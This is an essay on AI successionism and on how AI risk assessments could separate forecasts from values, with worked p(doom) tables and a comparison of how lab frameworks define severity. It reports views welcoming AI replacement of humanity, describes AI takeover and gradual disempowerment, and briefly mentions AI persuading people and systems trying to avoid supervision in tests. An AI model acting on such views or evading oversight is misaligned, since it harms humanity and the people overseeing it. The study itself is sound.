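The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement. In notes quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he argues that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more energy, that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which this has gone further, and that e/acc should help the process along. Even if he is right about the physics, the tendency alone isn't a reason to help, just as the fact that forest fires convert energy into entropy very effectively isn't a reason to start more of them. Verdon also needs a value judgement, and he seems to accept this. According to Vox, he has called e/acc a "meta-religion" about "having faith" in the universe's drive towards greater intelligence.

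### How much the documents show

These texts show that some intelligent people hold the position and can give reasons for it, but they provide very little evidence of how common it is. The only available estimates of the share of researchers who hold it are guesses, such as Critch's 1% to 10%.

Vox reports that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's symposium in New York in September 2025, and calls successionism influential. But attending doesn't imply agreement, since one speaker, the former congressman Brad Carson, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that Carson was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him, which suggests that successionism is rare elsewhere. One researcher from a major AI company did tell Vox that he would be fine with humans not surviving, because AI systems had learned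 from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, believes that few people hold such views but some of them are in very influential positions. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* takes this remark from David Price's essay in the *Wall Street Journal*. Lanier was giving his impression and didn't count anyone. An interviewee whose views Qureshi summarises on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a reason to care about even a few successionists. Hardly anyone has the skills to build the most advanced AI, so the personal beliefs of those who do may affect everyone else.

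Second-hand reports can also make a position sound more extreme than it is. Landymore's headline says industry figures hope for human extinction, but nobody he quotes expresses that hope. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AI systems deciding to wipe out humanity, and Sutton replied that he didn't think human DNA was sacred. Landymore quotes a more guarded answer, in which Sutton thought it would be OK "if it was really true" that humans were holding the universe back. In the interview with Patel, Sutton also wanted any change to be voluntary. That condition seems hard to reconcile with wiping people out, so his considered view remains unclear.

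Larry Page, who co-founded Google, is an even less certain case. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents him as someone who would accept human extinction as a cost of creating AI. But in the conversation it quotes, Page predicted that humans would merge with machines and that many kinds of intelligence would compete until "the best would win". Elon Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page called him a "speciesist" and insisted that his own utopia was worth pursuing, which shows that Musk hadn't persuaded him, but not that he expected everyone to die and didn't mind.

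### Whether AI systems would care about anything worthwhile

Nate Soares, who helped devise the seven-step scale, would also welcome worthy AI successors, but he doubts that AI will care about other minds by default. He argues that humans can wish an ant queen well without her wishing them well in return. Developers would have to find a way to give AI the sympathy that humans have.

Christiano objected that Soares was too confident that AI would care nothing for people. He argued that humans care at least slightly about what weaker creatures want, and that AI systems might too. Very little concern could be enough to provide for people. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) estimated in *No Easy Eutopia* that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. If AI left people a trillionth of that, they would have a fiftieth of a galaxy, far more than they would need to go on living comfortably. Christiano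 still thought that allowing an AI takeover would probably be a mistake, even if it didn't kill billions of people.

Soares doubted that an AI with slight concern for people would help them in ways they would accept. He said he might pay five dollars to satisfy the preferences of fish, but not if the same money could turn them into creatures that had learned the meaning of friendship, which he would value more. An AI might treat people similarly. Another participant worried that an AI with a trace of kindness might also have a trace of cruelty, and preferred being killed to taking that risk. Christiano replied that most people who want to help a creature will try something else if it clearly dislikes the help. Soares and Christiano would both prefer a kind AI to an indifferent one, so this part of their disagreement is about what training produces.

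Kulveit raises the related concern that an AI may convince its makers it would be a worthy heir only because it is persuasive. Some users of ChatGPT's 4o model became emotionally dependent on it or campaigned for AI rights after talking to it. He thinks this shows only that the model could persuade people, not that it had made progress in moral philosophy, and later systems will be better at persuasion.

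### Consent and loyalty to humanity

Other objections would apply even if the successors were certain to be conscious and happy. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could get their way only by force or trickery. He also thinks people alive today have no right to make an irreversible decision for everyone who might live later, or to betray the ancestors who struggled to get humanity this far.

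The appeal to ancestors would count too many changes as wrong. Many of them would have been appalled by the decline of their religions or the end of their monarchies, but few people today think that makes those changes wrong. Christiano made a similar point when he tried to put the case for succession more fairly than he thought Soares had. People today benefit from changes in values that earlier generations might have wanted to prevent. And if humans kept conscious AI systems as servants forever to make sure that human values won, they would be treating those systems in a way they would hate to be treated themselves.

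Lack of consent is a stronger objection, and Sutton seems to concede it by wanting the change to be voluntary. But the two men would probably disagree about whose consent counts. A person can refuse a brain implant without affecting anyone else, but nobody can refuse to live in a world that AI systems dominate. If a company built successors while most of humanity objected, the change would be voluntary for its staff but not for the people who objected.

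Kulveit doesn't rule out eventual succession. He thinks humans could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and might then choose to hand over to AI. He objects to the forms of succession he expects if nobody prevents them. A patient successionist could agree with much of this and disagree only about how long to wait.

Some writers object even to a wise and unanimous handover. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that humanity has moral value simply as humanity, and that people can't make moral judgements about inhuman futures anyway. He illustrates the first claim with Pompeii, where election posters and jokes scratched on walls still let visitors feel connected to the people who died. The second claim is in tension with the first, because if people can't judge an inhuman future, they can't judge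 it to be worse than a human one. Most of Hoel's case therefore has to rest on loyalty to humanity, and he admits that what counts as human is partly subjective.

Vox reporter Sigal Samuel questions whether it makes sense to call AI systems more valuable from the point of view of the universe. She thinks value is always value to someone, and humans are valuable to humans. This is a good answer to anyone who claims that AI is more valuable in that sense. But conscious AI systems would presumably be valuable to themselves, so her principle gives humans, but not an impartial observer, a reason to favour humanity.

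### Why the view might spread

Kulveit is more interested in why people adopt successionism than in whether it is true. He argues that many people who build AI are under psychological strain because they want to think of themselves as good, but know the arguments that AI could be disastrous and are speeding it up. They may also feel sad about becoming obsolete and reluctant to end up on the losing side of history. Successionism relieves these feelings by presenting the end of human control as a noble achievement and AI's builders as heroes. Kulveit says that ideas that relieve a common strain tend to spread whether or not they are correct.

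This is a factual claim about psychology, and Kulveit offers no data on whether AI developers feel the strain or whether the most troubled ones are more likely to become successionists. Other responses would also relieve the strain, such as deciding that the risk is low or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. He acknowledges these responses and thinks they are more common.

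A commenter complained that Kulveit was psychologising his opponents before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who worry about AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar concerns about how belief in doom spreads. Explaining why people hold a belief can give reason to doubt it if the belief would have spread regardless of the evidence, but can't show that it is false. Such an explanation is even weaker against a value judgement, because people acquire most of their values, including the conviction that humanity should survive, through upbringing and social pressure.

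### What remains once people agree on the facts

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates three positions on human extinction. They would lead to different verdicts even if everybody agreed that AI successors would be conscious, happy and curious. On *equivalence views*, extinction is bad only if the way it happens is bad. On *further-loss views*, it is also bad because of what is lost afterwards. On *pro-extinctionist views*, it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

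Further-loss views divide again over succession, because people can disagree about what would be lost. Applying these positions to three versions of the same event gives quite different results:

| View | AI systems kill everyone, then flourish | People choose to have no more children, and AI systems flourish | People choose to have no more children, and only unconscious machines remain |
|---|---|---|---|
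| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the killing | Not bad | Not bad |
| Further loss, counting any good experiences | Terrible, because of the killing, but the future isn't lost | Little or no loss | Enormous loss |
| Further loss, counting human life and culture | Terrible, and the future is lost as well | Enormous loss | Enormous loss |
| Pro-extinctionist, for the sake of better lives | Depends on whether the better lives outweigh the killing | Good | A waste |

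In the middle column's case, nobody has died violently, everyone has consented and the successors are thriving. As far as anyone can describe this case, people who disagree about it disagree about values. Whether the successors are conscious changes the verdict under two of the four views.

People might also disagree about whether an AI system could matter more than a human. In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, Schwitzgebel notes that philosophers often speak of humans as having "full" moral status, as if nothing could rank above them. He asks whether some future beings might deserve priority over humans, as humans deserve priority over frogs. If so, a successionist wouldn't need large numbers of AI systems to outweigh humanity. Otherwise, a successionist would have to argue that AI lives would be more numerous or happier than human ones.

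In a 2018 essay on when unaligned AI would be morally valuable, Christiano suggested that some unaligned AI systems might make good successors and others wouldn't. This is a middle position between the view that humans must stay in charge and the view that any intelligent successor is acceptable. He distinguished an AI whose own suffering matters from an AI whose preferences would lead to a good future if it satisfied them. People should treat a dog kindly because it can suffer, but that is not a reason to let it run the world. A machine with no feelings could, in principle, fill the universe with happy beings. On his view, proof that an AI was conscious would show that people owe it decent treatment, but researchers would still have to find out what it would do with the universe.

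### Benevolent AI rule and the slow loss of influence

The first concern about a benevolent AI ruler is that it might not stay benevolent, and people might then have no way to remove it. Someone who opposes AI rule for this reason is predicting how the AI would behave, and might drop the objection if engineers could guarantee its benevolence. Anyone who would still object thinks self-government matters for its own sake.

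Moorhouse and MacAskill describe three theories of wellbeing that help explain why people differ here. Under *hedonism*, only good and bad experiences matter, so people under a kind AI ruler would lose nothing if they felt as good as before. Under *preference-satisfactionism*, wellbeing is getting what one wants, so the loss depends on how much people want to govern themselves. *Objective list* theories also count things such as knowledge and friendship, whether or not people enjoy them, and someone could add autonomy to the list. The three theories usually have similar practical implications today, but their implications would differ for an AI that could make people enjoy obeying it. Hedonists would not object to this, while many people who believe in autonomy would consider it worse than open oppression.

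Sutton points out that most people already have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons, and that even citizens of democracies barely control their governments. So the average person might hardly notice the difference under a good AI ruler. But citizens acting together can sometimes remove a government, even though each has only one vote, and they could never remove a permanent AI ruler. How much someone minds this change may depend on whether they value their own influence or humanity's.

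Kulveit and several colleagues argued in a 2025 paper on *gradual disempowerment* that humans could lose control without any AI seizing it. Companies need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human writers and audiences. This dependence forces institutions to serve people to some extent, even when those in charge would rather not. If AI systems take over more of the work, institutions will need people less. A state that raised most of its money from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as is already true of some governments that rely on oil revenue. Each institution could also weaken the others, as when rich companies lobby for laws that leave voters with less power.

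The paper treats people's loss of influence as a possible existential catastrophe, but readers might fear it for different reasons. Some will expect institutions that no longer need people to stop feeding and protecting them. These readers could change their minds if they came to believe that ordinary people would own enough shares in AI companies to live well, or that AI systems would keep defending the interests of the people they served. Others would regard losing influence as a catastrophe even if everyone became rich.

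Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a case in which humans would gradually lose control by legal means. Suppose a society gives digital beings full rights, including the vote. They multiply faster than humans, soon form a large majority and decide nearly everything. If 10 million humans share a country with 10 million digital citizens whose number doubles every year, humans are a minority after one year and less than 0.1% of voters after ten. People who think human values are especially important might see this as the loss of almost everything worthwhile, while those who think every mind counts equally would call it majority rule and consider it unjust to deny the digital citizens the vote.

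### A permanent halt to advanced AI

If governments permanently stopped the development of advanced AI, humans would stay in charge and no AI would replace them. Some people would be relieved. Others would see a disaster, because the halt would be a case of what Bostrom calls permanent stagnation if it also kept civilisation from maturing in other ways. The verdict would depend partly on whether enforcing a ban for thousands of years required constant surveillance or became easy once the necessary factories were gone. It would also depend on whether humanity could still cure most diseases and settle other planets without advanced AI, only more slowly.

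Suppose people agree that a halt would be peaceful but would confine humanity to the solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a flourishing galaxy could be billions of times more valuable than such a future. Someone who adds up wellbeing across everyone who ever lives, as the *total view* in population ethics does, will therefore think the halt loses nearly all the value the future could have had, even if nobody on Earth ever feels deprived. Someone who cares only about people who will exist anyway might regret the cures those people miss, but wouldn't mourn people who never existed. From some environmentalist or suffering-focused perspectives, leaving most of the cosmos untouched might be the best available outcome.

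A reversible halt is much less controversial. On the total view, a century's delay would sacrifice very little compared with never settling other galaxies, provided that humanity survived the century. Supporters and opponents of a "pause" may therefore have more similar values than it seems, and disagree mainly about whether a temporary ban would ever end.

### Pleasant but mediocre futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War and environmental destruction have ended, and animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on many moral views, this future would fall far short of what was possible, even though most people would call it an extraordinary success.

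Moorhouse and MacAskill set the value of extinction without a worthwhile successor at 0, and the value of a *best feasible* future at 1. Humanity would reach a best feasible future if things went exceptionally well, better than in 99.99% of the ways the future could go. A future worth at least 0.9 is *near-best*, or a "eutopia", and one worth at least 0.5 is *mostly great*. These values are defined by gambles, so valuing common-sense utopia below 0.5 means preferring a coin toss between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this preference seems strange. The coin toss is also a useful test, since many people who describe a happy future as a tragic waste would probably refuse it.

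One reason a good future might score so badly is that its value could be the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital beings. Suppose there are five factors, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Future | Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good at everything | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Perfect except for one flaw | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.20 |

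Someone who averages the scores will consider both futures close to the best, while someone who multiplies them will conclude that the flawed future has lost 80% of its value. The flaw might be that all the happy people are nearly identical, or that the digital servants who keep them comfortable live much worse lives than they could have. If the scores are multiplied, a future that is equally good on all five factors must score about 0.98 on each to reach 0.9 overall.

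Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the case where each score is random and independent of the rest. With five factors, a future that beats three-quarters of the others has a value of 0.034, while one that beats 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48. If 0.48 is taken as the best feasible value, about 1.5% of futures would be mostly great. If each future instead had the same score on all five factors, about 13% would be mostly great. Whether good qualities tend to occur together is an empirical question, so two people who both multiply the scores can still disagree about how hard it is to reach a great future.

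Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if it counts few futures as mostly great when nobody makes a serious effort to bring about the best outcome. Otherwise, it is *easygoing*. They think most plausible views are fussy. If value keeps growing in proportion to the resources used well, a civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves one 20-billionth of what it could have. A view that limits how much good can count may still be fussy, because very small amounts of suffering weigh heavily once the good has reached its limit. They find one kind of view that is probably easygoing. It subtracts the bad from the good in what humanity adds to the universe, then caps the result. They think this kind of view is implausible, partly because a tiny change in the balance of good and bad could take a future from no better than extinction to nearly perfect.

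Fussy and easygoing people may disagree partly over whether "catastrophe" should mean a loss compared with the present or compared with the best feasible future. They could agree that common-sense utopia is an enormous gain over the present, as it is on almost any view, and that it may still fall enormously short of the best feasible future. The dispute may also be partly factual. If aliens already occupy the galaxies that humanity could otherwise reach, the best feasible future is much less good, and a happy solar system comes closer to it.

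Any remaining disagreement about values would affect policy. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious policy with an ambitious one:

| | Eutopia | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambitious policy | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

For illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill value common-sense utopia at 0.0001 on a fussy view and 0.8 on an easygoing one, where eutopia is worth 1. If dystopia is worth −1, the ambitious policy is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 on both views. The cautious policy is worth about 0.05 on the fussy view and 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.77 on the easygoing one. A fussy adviser and an easygoing one who accepted every probability in the table would therefore recommend opposite policies. The fussy adviser would choose the ambitious policy, with four times the risk of extinction and a one-in-ten chance of dystopia,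 over a probable common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people are very happy.

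## How a risk assessment can separate forecasts from values

The fussy adviser and the easygoing one recommended opposite policies, but at least they could see why. They had one set of numbers for how likely each outcome was and another for how good it would be. Few published risk assessments provide both. The argument that they should has four premises and a conclusion:

1. How risky a person thinks AI is depends on how probable she thinks various futures are and on how bad she thinks each would be.
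2. People differ in both respects, and evidence that would correct a probability often leaves values unchanged.
3. A single figure that combines the two doesn't show how much each contributed.
4. People who use a risk assessment should be able to apply their own values to it, even if its authors have different ones.
5. Therefore, a risk assessment should report probabilities and badness separately, and show how the overall result changes when either of them changes.

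The fourth premise is itself a value judgement. Someone who is certain that AI succession would be an atrocity may see no reason to help successionists calculate their own risk figures, but she still has a selfish reason to want forecasts separated from values. If the best forecaster of AI progress is a successionist, his p(doom) is useless to her because it doesn't count AI succession as doom, but she could combine his probabilities for each future with her own values.

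Assessors can still call a future appalling, as long as readers can tell that judgment apart from the forecast of how likely that future is. Separate figures for likelihood and value would also help a coalition find out whether its members support the same policy for incompatible reasons. The main drawback is complexity, since ministers and journalists often want one number, and some will pick whichever number suits them from a table.

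### A procedure in four steps

The first step is to describe the futures without value words. The names "human-led flourishing" and "benevolent AI rule" are convenient labels, but they would be poor survey questions because "flourishing" and "benevolent" already tell respondents what to think. A questionnaire could use descriptions like these instead:

| Future | Description in the questionnaire |
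|---|---|
| 1. Human-led flourishing | In 2200, five billion or more humans are alive, and most rate their lives at least 8 out of 10. Human institutions can overrule or switch off any AI system. |
| 2. Benevolent AI rule | As many humans are alive, and they rate their lives as highly. AI systems make the laws and allocate resources, and no group of humans could change this. |
| 3. Conscious AI successors | No humans are alive, because people stopped having children. AI systems run an industrial civilisation. They have experiences, and they nearly always want those experiences to continue. |
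| 4. Unconscious AI future | No humans are alive, for the same reason. AI systems run an industrial civilisation of the same size. They have no experiences. |

The third and fourth descriptions specify how humanity ended because many people would judge a massacre differently from a decline in births. A real questionnaire would need separate entries for futures in which AI systems kill everyone, and an entry for "anything else".

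The second step is to ask how probable each future is, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. The question should also state what governments and companies do in the meantime. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the 2026 survey of 272 experts, asked for forecasts under business as usual and again under "pragmatic mitigations". It deliberately described these mitigations only briefly, and acknowledges that experts may have imagined different policies. But its three-round format is worth copying. In the second and third rounds, experts saw the other participants' ratings and reasons and could revise their own answers, so someone who had misread a definition had a chance to notice.

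The third step is to ask how bad each future would be if it happened. Respondents need a scale with fixed points, such as 0 for future 1 and 100 for future 4. Gambles can define the scores in between. Suppose a respondent would be equally content with a guarantee of future 2 or a lottery with an 80% chance of future 1 and a 20% chance of future 4. Her score for future 2 is then 20. Respondents should be free to give scores below 0 or above 100, since a successionist may prefer future 3 to future 1.

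The last step is to publish the table of probabilities, the table of badness scores, and the range of results from combining them. With 20 forecasts and five sets of values, there are 100 results. A reader can find the set of values closest to her own and see how much the results still vary between forecasters.

### Swapping forecasts and values

Suppose researcher A reports a p(doom) of 70% and researcher B reports 10%. The first two steps show what each expects to happen, and both researchers also say which futures they count as doom.

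| Future | A's forecast | B's forecast | Doom for A? | Doom for B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-led flourishing | 30% | 60% | No | No |
| 2. Benevolent AI rule | 25% | 20% | Yes | No |
| 3. Conscious AI successors | 20% | 10% | Yes | No |
| 4. Unconscious AI future | 25% | 10% | Yes | Yes |

Anyone can now apply one researcher's values to the other's forecast:

| | A's values | B's values |
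|---|---|---|
| A's forecast | 70% | 25% |
| B's forecast | 40% | 10% |

The gap between A and B is 60 points. If A kept her forecast but adopted B's values, her figure would fall from 70% to 25%, so values seem to account for 45 points and forecasts for the other 15. But if she adopted B's forecast first, her figure would fall to 40%, and adopting his values would then take it to 10%, so forecasts and values would account for 30 points each.

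The order matters because A and B disagree about both whether futures 2 and 3 are doom and how likely those futures are. A gives them 45% between them and B gives them 30%, so the same difference in values has a larger effect on A's forecast. Neither order is more correct. The usual compromise is to average the two, which attributes 37.5 points to values and 22.5 to forecasts. It is still better to publish all four results, since the average alone would hide that the split depends on the order.

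A and B are invented examples meant to make the calculation clear and aren't typical. The podcast study and the adversarial collaboration suggest that experts' disputes about extinction are mostly about causes and forecasts. The same table, filled in with real answers, could show whether this is also true of disputes about futures such as benevolent AI rule.

### What a yes-or-no count loses

A counts three futures as doom, but she may not think them equally bad. Suppose she scores benevolent AI rule at 20, conscious AI successors at 50 and the unconscious AI future at 100. B scores the first two at 0 and the third at 100. The risk formula then gives an expected badness for each combination:

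| | A's values | B's values |
|---|---|---|
| A's forecast | 40 | 25 |
| B's forecast | 19 | 10 |

The gap is now 30 points. Their different values account for 15 points using A's forecast and 9 using B's, an average of 12, and their different forecasts account for the other 18. Replacing the yes-or-no count with scores changes the main source of the measured disagreement from values to forecasts, although neither researcher has changed their mind. The count exaggerated their difference in values because A's mild objection to benevolent AI rule counted as total condemnation.

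A yes-or-no count can also make a useful policy look worthless. Suppose a safety measure would move 10 percentage points of A's probability from the unconscious AI future to benevolent AI rule. Her p(doom) would stay at 70%, because both futures count as doom, but her expected badness would fall from 40 to 32. If B preferred conscious AI successors to human-led flourishing and scored them at −10, the count would still put them in the same category as a future he merely tolerates.

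Scores also have a weakness, because they treat the distance between futures 1 and 4 as 100 for everyone, even though one person may care far more about it than another. A's 40 and B's 10 therefore don't show that A is four times as worried as B. They show how the two verdicts differ on a common scale, and each researcher can use their own scores to compare policies.

### Choosing and describing the futures

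Someone could object that no list of futures is neutral, because choosing what to include is a value judgement. The four futures differ in whether humans or AI are in control and whether the machines are conscious. They leave out how equally wealth is shared and what happens to animals, so a respondent who cares most about those things can't express that in her answers.

The best-known criticism of this kind is Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp's 2021 paper *Democratising Risk*. They argued that researchers studying existential risk had adopted an unrepresentative moral outlook, hoping for a vast, technologically advanced future and judging a catastrophe by how much of that future it would destroy. They also objected to vague definitions and arbitrary categories of risk. If a small group with similar values decides which futures to study, its values can shape the results even when every question sounds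 neutral.

This is a good reason to be careful about who writes the list. Cremer and Kemp still recommended studying the ethics of extinction separately from how extinction and global catastrophes might happen, and they criticised the field partly for mixing the two.

A description of a future is useful if people with opposing values accept it as accurate and detailed enough to judge how bad that future would be, even if it isn't perfectly neutral. A successionist and someone who dreads succession could each read the description of future 3 and say what is missing. If a missing detail would greatly change anyone's badness score, the organisers should split the future in two.

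The 2026 survey of experts included harm to AI systems themselves among its 24 risks, but none of the ten areas of harm on its severity scale covered AI systems. The organisers told experts to use the column for human and civil rights and "adjust for AI systems where appropriate". Experts found this difficult, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than a view about the risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* therefore leaves these ratings out of its main charts and warns readers not to treat the low scores as a judgement that AI welfare is unimportant.

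A risk assessment can ask about only a limited number of separate futures, because nobody can give careful answers about hundreds. The organisers still have to decide which concerns to include, and people they never consulted may disagree with their choices. But if the list is published, those people can see what is missing and propose additions, which they couldn't do if the only output were a p(doom).

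### Whether forecasts are free of values

Philosophers of science have a more general objection. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to accept or reject hypotheses without being certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough. This depends on how serious a mistake would be. A company should have stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one *inductive risk*.

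Suppose a laboratory has to classify an AI system as either safe or dangerous. Let p be the probability that it is dangerous, L the loss from calling a dangerous system safe, and M the loss from calling a safe system dangerous. The laboratory should call it safe only if

p × L < (1 − p) × M, or p < M/(L + M).

If L is 99 times M, the system counts as safe only when p is below 1%. If L is four times M, the limit is 20%. Two laboratories that both put p at 5% but used these different ratios would publish opposite verdicts because their values differ.

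In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets AI laws, OpenAI explains that it has sometimes treated models as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule this out. That may be sensible, but someone who sees only the classification can't tell how much of it comes from evidence and how much from caution.

Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. The two laboratories would both publish 5%, and each reader could apply her own limit. Rudner had anticipated this reply. He thought that a scientist who reports 5% has accepted the hypothesis that the evidence supports 5%, and has to decide when she is sure enough of that.

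Jeffrey seems to be right about the final report. A forecaster can state her probability without first accepting a theory about that probability, and a proper scoring rule rewards her for stating it honestly, whatever the reader has at stake. She does have to decide how long to investigate before reporting, which depends on the stakes, but stopping early should make her less confident without pushing her answer towards one side.

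Values are harder to remove from the work that comes before the report. Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, discussed studies of whether the chemical dioxin causes cancer. Pathologists examining the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed tumours. A pathologist who fears missing a poison more than raising a false alarm may classify more borderline slides as cancerous, and a statistician who later uses the counts won't know that this fear affected them.

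Tests of AI systems contain similar borderline cases. Suppose evaluators read the records of 1,000 test runs to see how often a system tried to avoid supervision, and find 40 clear attempts and 60 ambiguous ones. A cautious evaluator will report a rate of 10% and a relaxed one 4%, and a forecast based on either figure will reflect that evaluator's attitude to mistakes. The evaluators could reduce the problem by publishing both rates, or by having people with opposing views classify the ambiguous runs. Values would still have some influence, because the evaluators can't publish every choice they make. Separation is therefore a matter of degree, but it can still be worthwhile, since forecasts that values influence slightly are more useful than p(doom) figures that depend on them openly and heavily.

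### Believing what suits one's values

People may also adjust their forecasts to fit their values. A researcher who longs for AI successors may persuade herself that they will probably be conscious, and someone who hates the idea may decide that they won't be. The link between experts' forecasts and values in the German survey may reflect this. Forecasts can also shape values, as Kulveit suggested when he described people who come to accept AI succession because they think it will happen anyway.

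The figures for A and B would be misleading if their values had distorted their forecasts. The swap attributed 22.5 of the 60 points to forecasts and 37.5 to values. If this distortion had produced a third of the 22.5 points, values would account for 45 points. The calculation shows how much each table contributes, but not why people filled them in as they did.

When respondents give a single figure that combines probability and value, their values can still bias their forecasts, but researchers can't detect it. With separate answers, researchers can check whether people who rate a future highly also tend to think it likely. They can ask half the respondents about values first and the other half about probabilities first, and see whether the order changes the forecasts. They can also use forecasts from people who have predicted nearer events accurately, or compare forecasts from people who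 want different futures. If someone who welcomes AI succeeding humanity and someone who dreads it independently give similar probabilities, wishful thinking is a less likely explanation for either forecast.

People may also answer dishonestly. A campaigner for stricter laws can exaggerate the probability of a disaster, how bad it would be, or both. Scoring rules can't discourage this in forecasts about 2200 or in badness scores.

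### When badness depends on facts

A score for how bad an outcome would be can contain a hidden forecast. Suppose two people are asked how bad it would be, from 0 to 100, if AI systems peacefully replaced humanity, and both say 60. The first would score it 0 if the AI systems were conscious and 100 if they weren't. She thinks there is a 40% chance that they would be conscious, so her average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60. The second would score it 60 either way. If scientists proved that the AI systems would be conscious, the first person's score would fall to 0 and the second person's would stay at 60.

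Organisers can separate forecasts from values by asking *conditional questions*: how likely AI systems are to replace humanity, how likely they are to be conscious if they do, and how bad replacement would be if they are conscious and if they aren't. The first two answers can be calculated from the probabilities that A and B gave the four futures. A gives a 45% chance that humans will be gone, and a 20% chance that they will be gone and their successors conscious. She therefore thinks that if humans are replaced, there is a 44% chance (20/45) that their successors will be conscious. B's figure is 50% (10/20). They nearly agree about machine consciousness, which their p(doom) figures don't show, but they disagree about how likely AI systems are to replace humanity and whether replacement by conscious systems would be a loss.

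Each extra condition makes the questionnaire longer. Three yes-or-no facts about the successors, such as whether they are conscious, are happy and preserve human culture, produce eight versions of one future, and five produce 32. Organisers could add a condition only when it would greatly change somebody's score.

Some uncertainty about how bad a future would be can remain even when the facts are known. A respondent may know exactly what future 2 would be like and still not be sure whether self-government matters for its own sake. She could give a range, or one score for each moral view she takes seriously. An average would make her look like someone who was certain that self-government matters a little. Uncertainty about consciousness may be partly of this kind, since two people could agree about everything that happens inside a machine and still disagree about whether to call it an experience.

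### How official and company documents define severity

AI laboratories and official bodies mostly set a threshold for harm and then ask how likely AI is to cross it, instead of using badness scores. In OpenAI's governance framework, severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently because one follows the law and the other follows the company's own approach.

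Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no general number for how much harm counts as catastrophic. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. One threshold is more specific, covering AI that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons capable of at least as much harm as COVID-19. The research paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order as examples of catastrophe.

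| Source | Harm that counts | Implied value of one death |
|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable damage to society | $100,000 |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Over 50 deaths or $1 billion lost in one incident | $20 million |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Roughly $100 million |
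| *Dimensional Characterization* | Several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order | None |
| Anthropic | Existential threats or destabilisation of global systems | None |

The last column shows that a document can contain a precise value judgement without defending or even mentioning it. Nobody chose these thresholds to put a value on a human life, and the column shouldn't be taken as anyone's considered view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* is unusually open about the value judgements in its scale. It acknowledges that the scale places permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as one million deaths, though it might be closer in badness to 100 million, and that small changes to the scale could move individual risks above or below its 10% mark.

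The definitions give different answers for the four futures. Benevolent AI rule involves no deaths or economic losses, so it isn't severe harm under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The company's governance framework lists loss of control as a category of risk, but its numerical examples of severe harm are also deaths and economic losses. Under Anthropic's wording, the answer depends on whether the reader considers permanent AI rule an existential threat. The 2025 paper also treats existential risks, which it defines as threats to humanity's long-term potential, as a subset of catastrophic risks. A comfortable transfer of power to AI might destroy that potential without killing anyone or causing much disruption, and it is unclear whether the paper's definition of catastrophe would cover it.

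In its executive summary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence written for governments and led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes some risks as potentially "severe". Readers can't tell from this word alone whether benevolent AI rule would qualify. A review for dozens of governments may need wording that all of them can accept, but each government can then read its own values into it.

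These definitions may soon change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. That level describes what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Tests can provide evidence of such abilities without anyone judging how bad an attack would be, so capability levels partly separate facts from values. A company still makes a value judgment when it chooses the level at which it will require stronger safeguards.

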